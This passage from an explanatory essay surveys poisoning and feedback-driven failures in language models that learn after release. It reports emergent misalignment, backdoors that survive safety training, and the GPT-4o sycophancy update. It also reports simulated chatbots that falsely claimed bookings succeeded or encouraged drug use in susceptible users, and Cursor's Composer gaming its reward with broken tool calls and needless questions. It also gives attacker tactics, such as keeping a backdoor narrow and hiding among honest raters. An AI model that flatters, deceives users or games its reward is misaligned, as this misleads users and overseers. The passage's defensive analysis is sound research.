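Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. Larger models were generally more susceptible.

They also found that misalignment appeared late in training, after the affected models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding task. In GPT-4o, a much smaller step size removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the task performance. A live update that makes small changes to the weights might therefore cause less misalignment than the training in these experiments did, unless an attacker keeps supplying similar feedback over many updates.

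Results for newer models are mixed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then measured eight kinds of bad behavior outside the subject of the training data, on a scale from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the worst possible result). Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306, and four smaller Qwen and Gemma models scored around 0.2. The two most recently released models scored lowest, with Gemma-4-31B at 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B at 0.001.

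This doesn't show that newer models are immune. Domingues and colleagues trained small add-ons instead of the full weights, and in Qwen3.8-27B the add-ons left an important part of most layers untouched. Gemma-4-31B still scored 0.425 for deception. Ministral-3-14B also lost general ability, which may explain some of its high score. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, but the largest model they tested had only 70 billion weights. The commercial models in all these experiments date from early 2025 or earlier.

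### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

The training data doesn't have to contain anything harmful. In December 2025 Betley and a different group of colleagues described "weird generalization". One of their datasets had 90 questions whose answers, such as Wagner for favorite composer, matched Adolf Hitler's biography but never named him. All 90 asked for the reply in an unusual format, and the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples.

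GPT-4.1 trained on this mixture normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. When a question asked for the unusual format, the model often answered as Hitler. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, it gave his name 31% of the time when asked for its own, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The biographical answers made up about 3% of the data. Someone checking them one at a time would have had little reason to remove any, because details such as a liking for Wagner fit many people. However, training made seven passes through the data, and the attacker again needs control over the answers.

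### What happens when the bad data is diluted?

In the original study, every training example was bad, but a live update would mix the attacker's examples with many more ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues tried different mixtures in a dataset of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong for health advice, and once 75% were wrong for code. Few attackers could supply such a large share of the feedback on a popular product.

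A lower rate on the usual test questions can be misleading, though. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat and tested the models in two ways. They first asked the standard questions as usual, then added an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string, which resembled the code in the training data:

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, usual questions | GPT-4o, with code instruction | GPT-4.1, usual questions | GPT-4.1, with code instruction |
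|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The percentages are misaligned answers. Even with 5% insecure code, some misalignment appeared when the question resembled the training data.

The two-weight example shows how training on ordinary chat can confine the bad behavior to code without removing it. Suppose training continues until s reaches 1 on the poisoned code requests, which have features (1, 1). Both weights rise together and stop at 0.5, so the money question, with features (0, 1), also gets 0.5. If we add ordinary chat with features (0, 1) and train for a harmless reply, s must be 0 on the chat and still 1 on the code requests, which requires w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The money question now gets 0, but the same question formatted as code has features (1, 1) and gets 1.

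The same thing happened when the harmful and harmless data were more alike. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the same effect without any ordinary data when every bad example contained a trigger. A Qwen model trained only on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 22.8% of the time with the trigger and never without it.

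A coding assistant would learn from many honest programmers as well as from the attacker, so its ordinary data would include a lot of code too. That should make it harder for the model to separate good behavior from bad by subject, which may help explain why Wang and colleagues needed so much insecure code when they mixed it with secure code. An attacker could get around this by choosing a distinctive context, such as one software library.

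We still don't know what would happen at the much smaller shares of bad data an attacker could realistically reach. The earlier finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor suggests that heavy dilution might not prevent a narrow effect, but that test did not measure whether the effect spread to other subjects. None of the mixing experiments described here used ratings from a small group of hostile users. Such ratings may well have a weaker effect, since the attack through feedback buttons rarely made the model include invented facts in open-ended answers.

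### Would anyone notice?

Widespread damage hurts the company, but it also makes an attack easier to detect. If 6% of a model's answers to ordinary questions are misaligned, a test that collects 50 answers has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are misaligned, a test needs about 3,000 answers for the same chance, and a popular chatbot produces that many quickly. Users would soon post the worst answers online. Similarly, the dictionary attack on email filters was much easier to notice than the focused one.

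This makes broad misalignment a poor choice for most of the attackers described earlier. A seller wants the model to recommend a product, and a criminal wants it to write one kind of insecure code. If the model also started to praise Nazis and the company restored an earlier version, either attacker's work would be undone. Only someone who wanted to embarrass the company would benefit from broad misalignment, and only until staff fixed the model.

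A careful attacker would therefore try for a narrow effect or a backdoor, but may not be able to control how far the effect spreads. Reddy and colleagues cite Soligo and others, who argue that a broadly misaligned solution is more stable and fits the training data better than a narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to teach a model the narrow task equally well with less misalignment, but found no strong examples of this. Schreiber and Goldstein taught a model most of the task without the spread by stopping training early, but an attacker who only sends feedback can't decide when training stops.

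Honest users may solve this problem for the attacker, because their good conversations on other subjects are the kind of data that confined misalignment to code in the mixing experiments. A company could ask such a model any number of ordinary questions and find nothing wrong. The standard questions can also miss changes that aren't hidden behind a trigger. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on the original eight questions, although their score for discrimination had risen by 0.18.

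Looking inside the model might give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. But a monitor for one internal pattern may not work for every attack. Li and colleagues compared an Olmo model trained on insecure code with one trained on bad medical advice, and found that the internal directions associated with misalignment had almost nothing in common. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made its answers worse.

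## Can learning from users go wrong without an attacker?

Feedback from honest users can make a language model worse. People sometimes prefer a reply that flatters them to one that helps them, and a model trained on their reactions will then flatter more. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT for this reason in April 2025, and did not mention an attack in either of its two accounts of the episode.

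### What training on reactions rewards

A spam filter trains on messages that already have labels. If a reader has marked a message as spam, the filter can reduce its error on that example only by scoring the message as spam. Once in use, the filter affects which labels it gets later, because readers rarely report mail that never reached their inbox, but its training does not reward it for that effect.

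A language model trained on users' reactions writes the text they react to. Suppose many people ask about a weak business plan. If the model points out the flaw, 54% of them click thumbs-up, and if it praises the plan, 64% do. Training on those clicks makes praise more likely, even though it helps nobody. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training to maximize a reward always creates an incentive to influence whoever gives it. A model can learn to influence users without planning to, as long as its replies vary and some get good ratings for bad reasons.

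The difference comes from how a model is trained, not what type of model it is. A language model trained only on fixed labels would not have this incentive, but a video recommender trained to increase viewing time would.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes to GPT-4o, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them).

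The business plan shows how this can happen. Say the primary signal gives the honest reply 0.8 and the praise 0.6, while the clicks give them 0.54 and 0.64. If the clicks have weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, praise gets the higher total when

0.1*w* > 0.2(1 − *w*),

which means when *w* is above two-thirds. The numbers are invented, but they show that several small changes can reverse the result together when none of them would do so alone.

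OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so this one partly repeated the signal used in training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the A/B test instead. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the testers were told to focus on tone and style, with no explicit mention of sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy either, although OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

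The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained that the model had become fawning. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night, the company responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

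In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the second, on May 2, it promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would rely more on hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain versions early, and announce even subtle updates.

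The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes, so we don't know how much of the flattery that signal caused. Relying on long-term satisfaction may not fully fix the problem, since some people could enjoy flattery for months.

### Models that singled out susceptible users

The GPT-4o update affected users in general, but Williams and colleagues found in simulations that training on feedback could also produce a model that behaved badly with only a few people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations using KTO, the method for single ratings described earlier, and collected new conversations with the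 updated model.

In the first experiments, all users were assumed to give feedback the model could exploit, and harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one test, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model began to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

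In a second experiment, users talked to a therapy chatbot about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Only 2% rewarded the model for encouraging the harmful behavior. After training, the model encouraged it in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The profiles of the 2% described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted without those descriptions. A real chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could have similar clues about its users.

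The other 98% of users did little to prevent this because their ratings came from conversations without those clues. The selection method may also have contributed to the problem. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) notes that each round had 160 conversations, of which only the top ten and bottom ten were used for training. If 2% of users were susceptible, about three of the 160 conversations would involve one, and a harmful reply that pleased that user could easily reach the top ten.

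Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that no attacker planted. Like a backdoor, it was hard to find with general tests. The model from the 2% experiment scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

They tried two remedies:

- **More safety training.** They mixed ordinary safety data into every round. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, it reduced the harmful behavior only a little, but it improved the benchmark scores and so made the model look safer than it was.
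- **Filtering.** Another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed the harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking test, however, it stopped the lies about successful bookings and left the model talking users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to recognize as harmful.

These experiments had no real users, and Williams and colleagues describe one of their four scenarios as unrealistic. They argue that the result matters if a small minority of real people would rate replies this way. That seems likely, but the 2% experiment covered only the therapy chatbot, and nobody knows how common such users are.

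### Later tests on other models

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two newer models to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The audience saw only the messages, not the product description or news article behind them, so it couldn't check the facts. The table gives the share of messages with false claims, before and after training on the audience's choices and comments:

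| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as 188.6% for Qwen's social media posts, but most of the absolute changes were small. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Few of those pitches contained false claims, so the preference must have come mostly from something else.

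Eshuijs and colleagues repeated three of the Williams scenarios with 11 models of up to 14 billion weights, mostly from older families. Half of the simulated users gave exploitable feedback. In the therapy chatbot scenario, larger models tended to exploit those users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. When the chatbot had no therapist role and had to infer from writing style which users wanted validation, larger models tended to do more harm, with a correlation of +0.81. The correlation was also positive for political questions, where harm meant agreeing with the user's ideology.

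Safety training gave some protection, because feedback training in this experiment could only reinforce replies that a model already produced fairly often. Two models without safety training became much more exploitative as therapy chatbots than their safety-trained counterparts. But the replies before feedback training didn't show which safety-trained models would go wrong. A company that learns from live feedback would therefore have to test each new version in the setting where people use it. None of these studies tested a model as large as those behind the popular chatbots.

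### Cursor's broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor has reported two cases from its five-hour training cycle for Composer. To edit code, Composer calls tools that read files or run commands. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it received no negative reward for them.

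Broken tool calls can become more common even if nothing rewards them directly. Training makes failed attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one, other replies become more likely, including the broken calls that training never penalizes. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty for a bad edit by asking the user a question instead. Some questions are useful, but there was no point at which asking more of them stopped improving the reward. The share of replies with edits would have fallen sharply if the engineers hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

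### Do real users expose bad behavior?

Cursor argues that real users make such tricks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but a programmer who needs working code will be less likely to accept the result, so each trick effectively becomes a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that a higher reward means a better model, provided the reward captures what users want.

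The argument is strongest when users soon find out that something is wrong, as they do when code fails to run. It is weak for flattery, because people who enjoy it have no reason to complain. The users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic version, and the programmers discussed earlier may accept insecure code because it works. Even in Cursor's second case, the engineers say that monitoring caught the problem, rather than user complaints.

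The GPT-4o episode also gives the argument some support. Within a few days of the full release, OpenAI recognized a problem that its own tests had missed. Users' written comments about the model were more informative than the average of their clicks.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, argues much as Cursor does that real feedback reduces the risk of reward hacking, where a system raises its reward without doing what its designers wanted. In live tests, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. But watch time doesn't measure whether people were glad afterward that they had kept watching.

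### Why Meta found user ratings unreliable

Meta's experience with its character chatbots suggests that ratings can be useful as a measurement and still make a poor training target. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that predictors of thumbs-up clicks and continued conversation largely agreed with the main reward model, which Meta trained on annotators' rankings. They nevertheless judged such predictors unsuitable for direct optimization because of four biases:

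- Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but rewarded the concrete answer that followed. The predictor therefore preferred long answers to questions.
- Many users clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night. The predictor learned to favor flattery, which Meta compares to the GPT-4o problem.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could do well by recognizing the activity without judging the reply.
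- The predictors relied too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply.

The first bias would discourage clarifying questions, while Cursor's reward encouraged too many of them. Both effects came from when people gave feedback and how engineers turned it into a number, not from anything the users of either company had asked for.

Annotators' rankings did not remove the problem entirely. For version 12, a reward model for user traffic scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, but one for internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. Depth of engagement fell by 2.9% in the live test. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted the reward model, and afterward treated rates above 65% as a warning sign. But their final measure was still engagement, so a chatbot that kept people talking by flattering them could have passed.

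### Telling an attack from an honest preference

In the business plan example, honest users approved of the praise 64% of the time and of the criticism 54% of the time. Attackers could produce the same figures. Suppose honest users approve of both replies 60% of the time, but 10% of raters are attackers who always approve of the praise and reject the criticism. The praise then gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 64%, and the criticism gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. A company that looks only at the totals can't tell these two cases apart, and training on either set of ratings pushes the model in the same direction.

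Researchers differ on how sharply they separate deliberate manipulation from other flawed feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* contrasts the sycophancy that OpenAI disclosed with such manipulation, while Williams and colleagues list malicious ratings as one of several kinds of imperfect feedback, alongside short-sightedness and a liking for validation.

A company can look for coordination, such as many new accounts rating the same obscure subject. But an attacker can hide among honest users by rewarding replies that both flatter the user and recommend a product.

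Another approach is to check what the feedback rewards, whoever gave it. *Bait* (2026) compares the average reward of planted "bait" replies with that of the other replies in the same group. If the bait scores higher, the method treats the reward as harmful and reverses its sign for training. This could catch a harmful preference among honest users as well as an attack, provided that the bait resembles the harm. It would not identify the cause, which the company needs to know to fix the problem. The company can delete attackers' ratings and train again, but if honest users caused the shift, there are no false ratings to delete, and the model will keep learning to flatter until the company changes what it rewards.

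## Can a poisoned update be undone?

A company that discovers a poisoned update can usually go back to an older version of the model quickly. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o. It is much harder to remove only what the attacker taught the model and keep what it has properly learned since. A company can do this exactly with a filter that counts words, but the only sure method for a language model is to retrain it without the poison, and even that fails if the company hasn't found all of it.

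### Why SpamBayes can forget exactly

In the earlier example, 101 attack messages raised the raw score of a word from 0 to 0.83. The word had appeared in 20 legitimate messages and no spam. To undo the attack, the operator subtracts 101 from both the word's spam count and the total number of spam messages. The counts return to 0 and 5,000, and the score returns to 0. The same subtraction works for every other word on the attacker's list.

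Subtracting the attack messages' counts leaves the filter identical to one that was never trained on them. This holds no matter how much mail arrived afterward, because the counts are sums and don't depend on the order of the messages. The filter keeps everything it learned from later mail.

The operator has to know which messages to subtract from the filter's counts, and must have kept them or a list of their words. Subtracting the attacker's messages can still leave damage if the filter trains on its own verdicts, because it may have misfiled legitimate mail while it was poisoned and then counted the words in that mail as spam. Someone has to find and relabel that mail separately.

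Old poison can also disappear without anyone noticing it. If a filter retrains from scratch every week on the last eight weeks of mail, attack messages from a single week drop out of the training set eight weeks later. A language model that learns after release usually has no such window, because each version starts from the weights of the one before.

### Why a training step can't be subtracted

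Each training step follows a gradient that depends on the network's current weights, so a poisoned update can't simply be subtracted later. A model with a single weight, w, illustrates why. If the loss for each example is (w − target)²/2 and the step size is 0.5, each example moves w halfway to its target.

The weight starts at 0. A poisoned example with a target of 10 moves it to 5, and an honest example with a target of 2 then moves it to 3.5. Without the poison, the honest example would have moved the weight from 0 to 1. If the company subtracts the poisoned step of 5 from the final weight, it gets −1.5 instead of 1.

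The subtraction fails because the poison also changed the honest step. Without the poison, that step would have raised the weight by 1, but it lowered it by 1.5 instead. In this tiny model we can work out the right correction of 2.5, because each later step halves the poison's effect. In a network with billions of weights, the effect depends on every example that came afterward, and in general the only way to find it exactly is to repeat the training without the poison.

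Live learning also makes an attack harder to undo, because honest users react to what the poisoned model writes and their reactions become training data. A company can delete the attacker's examples and retrain, but the remaining data still include conversations with poisoned versions of the model.

### What a rollback costs

Cursor can produce a new checkpoint every five hours. If a company working at that speed finds poison ten days after it entered the training data, it may have built as many as 48 later checkpoints on the bad update. It can return to the last checkpoint from before the attack, but it loses ten days of honest feedback, including any that corrected real faults.

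The company could try to recover that learning by repeating the 48 updates without the attacker's examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how much of Cursor's five-hour cycle is spent calculating the new weights. If the calculation takes one hour, repeating the updates would take two days, and users would meanwhile supply data for nine or ten more. If it takes nearly all five hours, the company would never catch up without extra computers. The model would also learn less reliably from the repeated updates, because the saved feedback is on replies that other checkpoints wrote.

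The company first has to decide how far back to go. If it can test for the bad behavior, and the behavior persists once it appears, it can find the first bad checkpoint among 48 in six tests, since each test halves the number of candidates. But a checkpoint that passes may already have been trained on some of the poisoned data. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents had a visible effect but 100 did not. A model restored from a point between those two amounts might look clean and need fewer new poisoned examples to go wrong again.

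A rollback also leaves everything outside the model unchanged. If the company has used the poisoned model's replies to train a smaller model, that model may have learned the same behavior. Insecure code that a coding assistant wrote stays in customers' programs. And if the false ratings are still in the company's logs, the next update can train the model on them again.

Removing most of the poisoned data may not be enough to undo an attack. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of an image classifier's training images. To simulate a developer who had found only some of them, they deleted a portion and retrained the classifier from scratch. Deleting 80% did not remove the damage, though in a set of 50,000 images that would leave only 100 manipulated ones. If language models behave similarly, a company that catches most of an attacker's accounts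 could restore a clean checkpoint, retrain on the remaining data, and end up with the same backdoor.

### Does later training wash the poison out?

Ordinary training can sometimes erase poison, as when updates from uncompromised phones gradually removed planted sentences from keyboard models. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poison in a model's original training text survives the later training that turns it into a chatbot. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned in the main tests. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and safe replies and applied DPO, the preference-tuning method described earlier.

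| What the poison taught | Needs a trigger? | Result after the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of replies were gibberish |
| Repeat a private prompt | Yes | Models with over 1 billion weights leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe replies |
| Prefer a chosen product or a false fact | No | A consistent bias toward the planted answer |

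The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned. The last attack would interest a seller most, because it affects every user who asks about the product. But Zhang and colleagues measured it by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to two prepared answers. The experiments with feedback buttons showed that a model can assign a false answer the higher probability in such a test yet rarely give that answer in conversation.

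The third result contradicted the best-known earlier study, *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in a Claude model, including one that made it insert vulnerabilities into code. The backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Zhang and colleagues point out that *Sleeper Agents* planted its backdoors with large amounts of malicious data after the original training, which few outside attackers could do. Zhang's models may have been too weak to learn the harmful behavior properly. Safety training had not returned them to normal, since they often produced broken text when the trigger was present.

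Souly and colleagues found stronger evidence that further training can remove a backdoor. They had taught several models to switch from English to German after a trigger, or to comply with harmful requests, and then continued training without poison:

- In Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, more training on ordinary text weakened the German backdoor slowly. In one test, five poisoned batches near the end of a run of 143,000 still had some effect after the remaining clean batches.
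- In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning on harmless examples reduced compliance with harmful requests almost to zero, but only after about 100,000 examples.
- In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 German questions answered in English cut the success rate of the German backdoor to below 30%. Similar training on 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero in Pythia.

The last result is encouraging because the corrective examples targeted the behavior and didn't depend on the trigger. A company that receives complaints about odd German replies could write corrective examples before it works out what triggers the replies. But it would still have to know about the behavior, and an attacker who wants one flaw in one software library will try not to attract complaints.

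In most of these results, later training quickly removes behavior that it directly opposes and only slowly removes other behavior. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and in Zhang and colleagues' test it stopped the attack on refusals. It doesn't teach a model how to respond to a strange trigger phrase, and the attack that made the model produce gibberish survived. The one-weight model fits this pattern too, since the effect of the poison shrinks only when later examples move that weight. *Sleeper Agents* is the main exception, perhaps because its models were larger.

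Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find. Right after Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes also set off the German replies. Further clean training quickly stopped this, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. A tester whose guesses only came close to the trigger would have been more likely to discover the backdoor before the extra training than after it.

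There is still little evidence about the models companies now sell, which use tools and act for the user. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that earlier work on poisoned training text measured only what chatbots write, and examines whether such poison can cause a harmful action after an agent's full training. It cites Souly and colleagues as showing that poison survives later tuning. But Souly and colleagues' own paper reports that it did not survive in the models they tested, and lists survival through realistic training as an open question.

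Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own models. A company would know the trigger, so it could check after each stage of training whether the backdoor still worked. It could also test whether its detection methods find the backdoors. For a model that learns from use, the company could plant some through simulated user ratings, a method that none of the persistence studies described here tested.

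### Can a model unlearn selected examples?

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining the model from scratch. Much of the research responds to privacy laws that give people a right to have their data deleted. Poisoned data is a hard test of these methods. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "unlearning", explains that an attacker wants to change a model's behavior, not to make it memorize a text. A model may therefore stop repeating a poisoned example but keep the behavior it learned from it.

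Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method the exact set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. Some methods continued training on the clean data. Others reversed the gradient steps for the poisoned examples, or retrained only the last layers of the network.

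None of the eight methods worked against every kind of poison. For the language test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 355 million weights, to judge whether film reviews were positive. They poisoned about 375 of the 25,000 reviews (1.5%) to create a backdoor, which made the model give the attacker's chosen answer when a review contained a particular word, such as "Disney". No method removed the backdoor's effect. Adding random noise during further training, which helped in some of the image tests, lowered GPT-2's accuracy by about 10%.

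Broad damage was easier to repair than targeted damage. In an image classifier, an indiscriminate attack that poisoned 2.5% of the training data reduced accuracy to 69.6%. Continued training on clean images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without the poison. The same method usually failed against targeted attacks, even when overall accuracy was good, so a company that checked only average accuracy would miss the failure.

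Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples moved the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a method with a limited budget may not be able to move them all the way back. The poison also moved the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect. In the earlier gradient formula, the inner product between the clean updates and the needed correction is close to zero, so more clean training does little to reverse the damage.

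*MUBox* (2025), which tested image classifiers, also found that the success of unlearning varied widely with the type of poisoning. It again assumed that the owner had already identified the poisoned data. One method preserved the classifier's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabeled images but not when unlearning 5,000.

A company will rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples, but one method has shown some promise without one. Selective Synaptic Dampening finds the weights that matter much more to the known bad examples than to the rest of the data, and shrinks them. In Goel and colleagues' tests, it removed a simple image backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned images were known. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, and it failed completely when the poisoned data had labels swapped between two classes. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed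 a version that cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Both studies aimed to correct a wrong label, which is a much narrower task than correcting what a language model writes.

An attacker can also target the process of removing poisoned data. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack by Marchant and colleagues on systems that unlearn approximately and retrain in full when the estimated error gets too large. The poisoned examples increase that error, so requests to delete them force the operator to retrain more often. This wouldn't corrupt the model's answers, but each recovery would take more computation.

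### Splitting the data into shards

Some methods avoid approximation by organizing the training so that less of it has to be repeated. The best known is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. The operator divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. To remove an example, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The operator also divides each shard into slices and saves a checkpoint before training on each new slice, so retraining can start from the last checkpoint saved before the model saw the bad example.

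With 20 equal shards, removing one example costs at most a twentieth of the full training. Poison usually comes in larger numbers. If 250 poisoned examples fall into the 20 shards at random, the chance that a given shard contains none is

(19/20)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000003,

so the company would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. It could instead assign each account to one shard, which would confine an attacker with a single account to one model. An attacker with hundreds of accounts would still reach them all.

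SISA suits a filter better than a chatbot. A company can easily combine the verdicts of twenty spam filters by majority vote, but with twenty language models it would have to run them all and combine their predictions for every word of a reply. Each model would also have been trained on only a twentieth of the data. A company might use shards only for the training on feedback, with a small add-on such as a LoRA module for each shard, but none of the studies described here tested this. Like any method that relies on retraining, SISA removes only the poison that the company has identified.

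### Which records make recovery possible?

Suppose a company finds that 300 fake accounts have been rating its model's answers. With good records, it can look up every example those accounts supplied and find that the first one entered update 12 of the last 48. It then restores the checkpoint saved after update 11 and repeats the 37 later updates without the fake accounts' data. If it doesn't know which examples entered which update, it has to guess how far back to go and can't rebuild the lost updates cleanly.

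For this to work, the company needs to have saved:

- each checkpoint, together with the optimizer state, the running figures that training uses to adjust the size of its steps
- the examples in each update, in order, with the reward each one received
- the account, date and model version behind each example
- the training code and settings for each update
- a list of other models and datasets that used the model's output

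Souly and colleagues' work on Pythia shows the value of such records. Pythia's developers had published the code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states, so outside researchers could resume the original training from several points and see how poisoned data affected the model at each one. Jackson and colleagues explain how Cursor makes and tests its checkpoints, but not how long it keeps them or whether it can trace a programmer's reaction to a particular update.

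Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so 48 checkpoints would need 96 terabytes, plus perhaps several times as much for the optimizer states. The training text for each update, at ten billion tokens, would add roughly 40 gigabytes. A company that trains such models can afford to store all of this for weeks or months, and could keep fewer of the older checkpoints.

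Privacy is harder to reconcile with recovery. Conversations can contain medical details or a customer's unpublished code, and a company that promises to delete them after 30 days can't repeat an update from two months ago. For each deleted example, it could keep only a coded account number and the number of the update that used it. Those records would still show which checkpoints an attacker's examples had affected, but the company would have to give up what the model learned from honest users in those updates or collect new data to replace it.

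## Which safeguards from spam filtering work for language models?

A language model company can copy most of the safeguards that Google used for Gmail's filter, but they will protect the model less well. Several of them involve testing a new version before release, and a test can cover only a tiny part of what people ask a language model. Limits on how much each account contributes carry over best, if the limit is a number of examples rather than a share of the data.

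Bursztein published Google's list of defenses in 2018, alongside his account of the attempts to skew Gmail's filter. Nelson and colleagues had already proposed a defense for the SpamBayes filter in 2008. Companies that train language models also have tools the early filters lacked, such as other language models that can read the training data.

### Limits on each contributor

Bursztein recommended limiting how many examples each user can contribute, so that a small group can't supply much of the training data. Alternatively, each further example from the same user could count for less. Both rules work only if an attacker can't easily get more accounts.

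In their two-option tests, Hillel and colleagues began to see a clear effect at roughly 100 poisoned ratings. Suppose 100 are enough to change a model's answer. Without a limit on ratings per account, one account could supply them all. With a limit of two, the attacker would need 50 accounts. These would cost $5 at the 10 cents per account assumed earlier, while 50 subscriptions at $20 each would cost $1,000.

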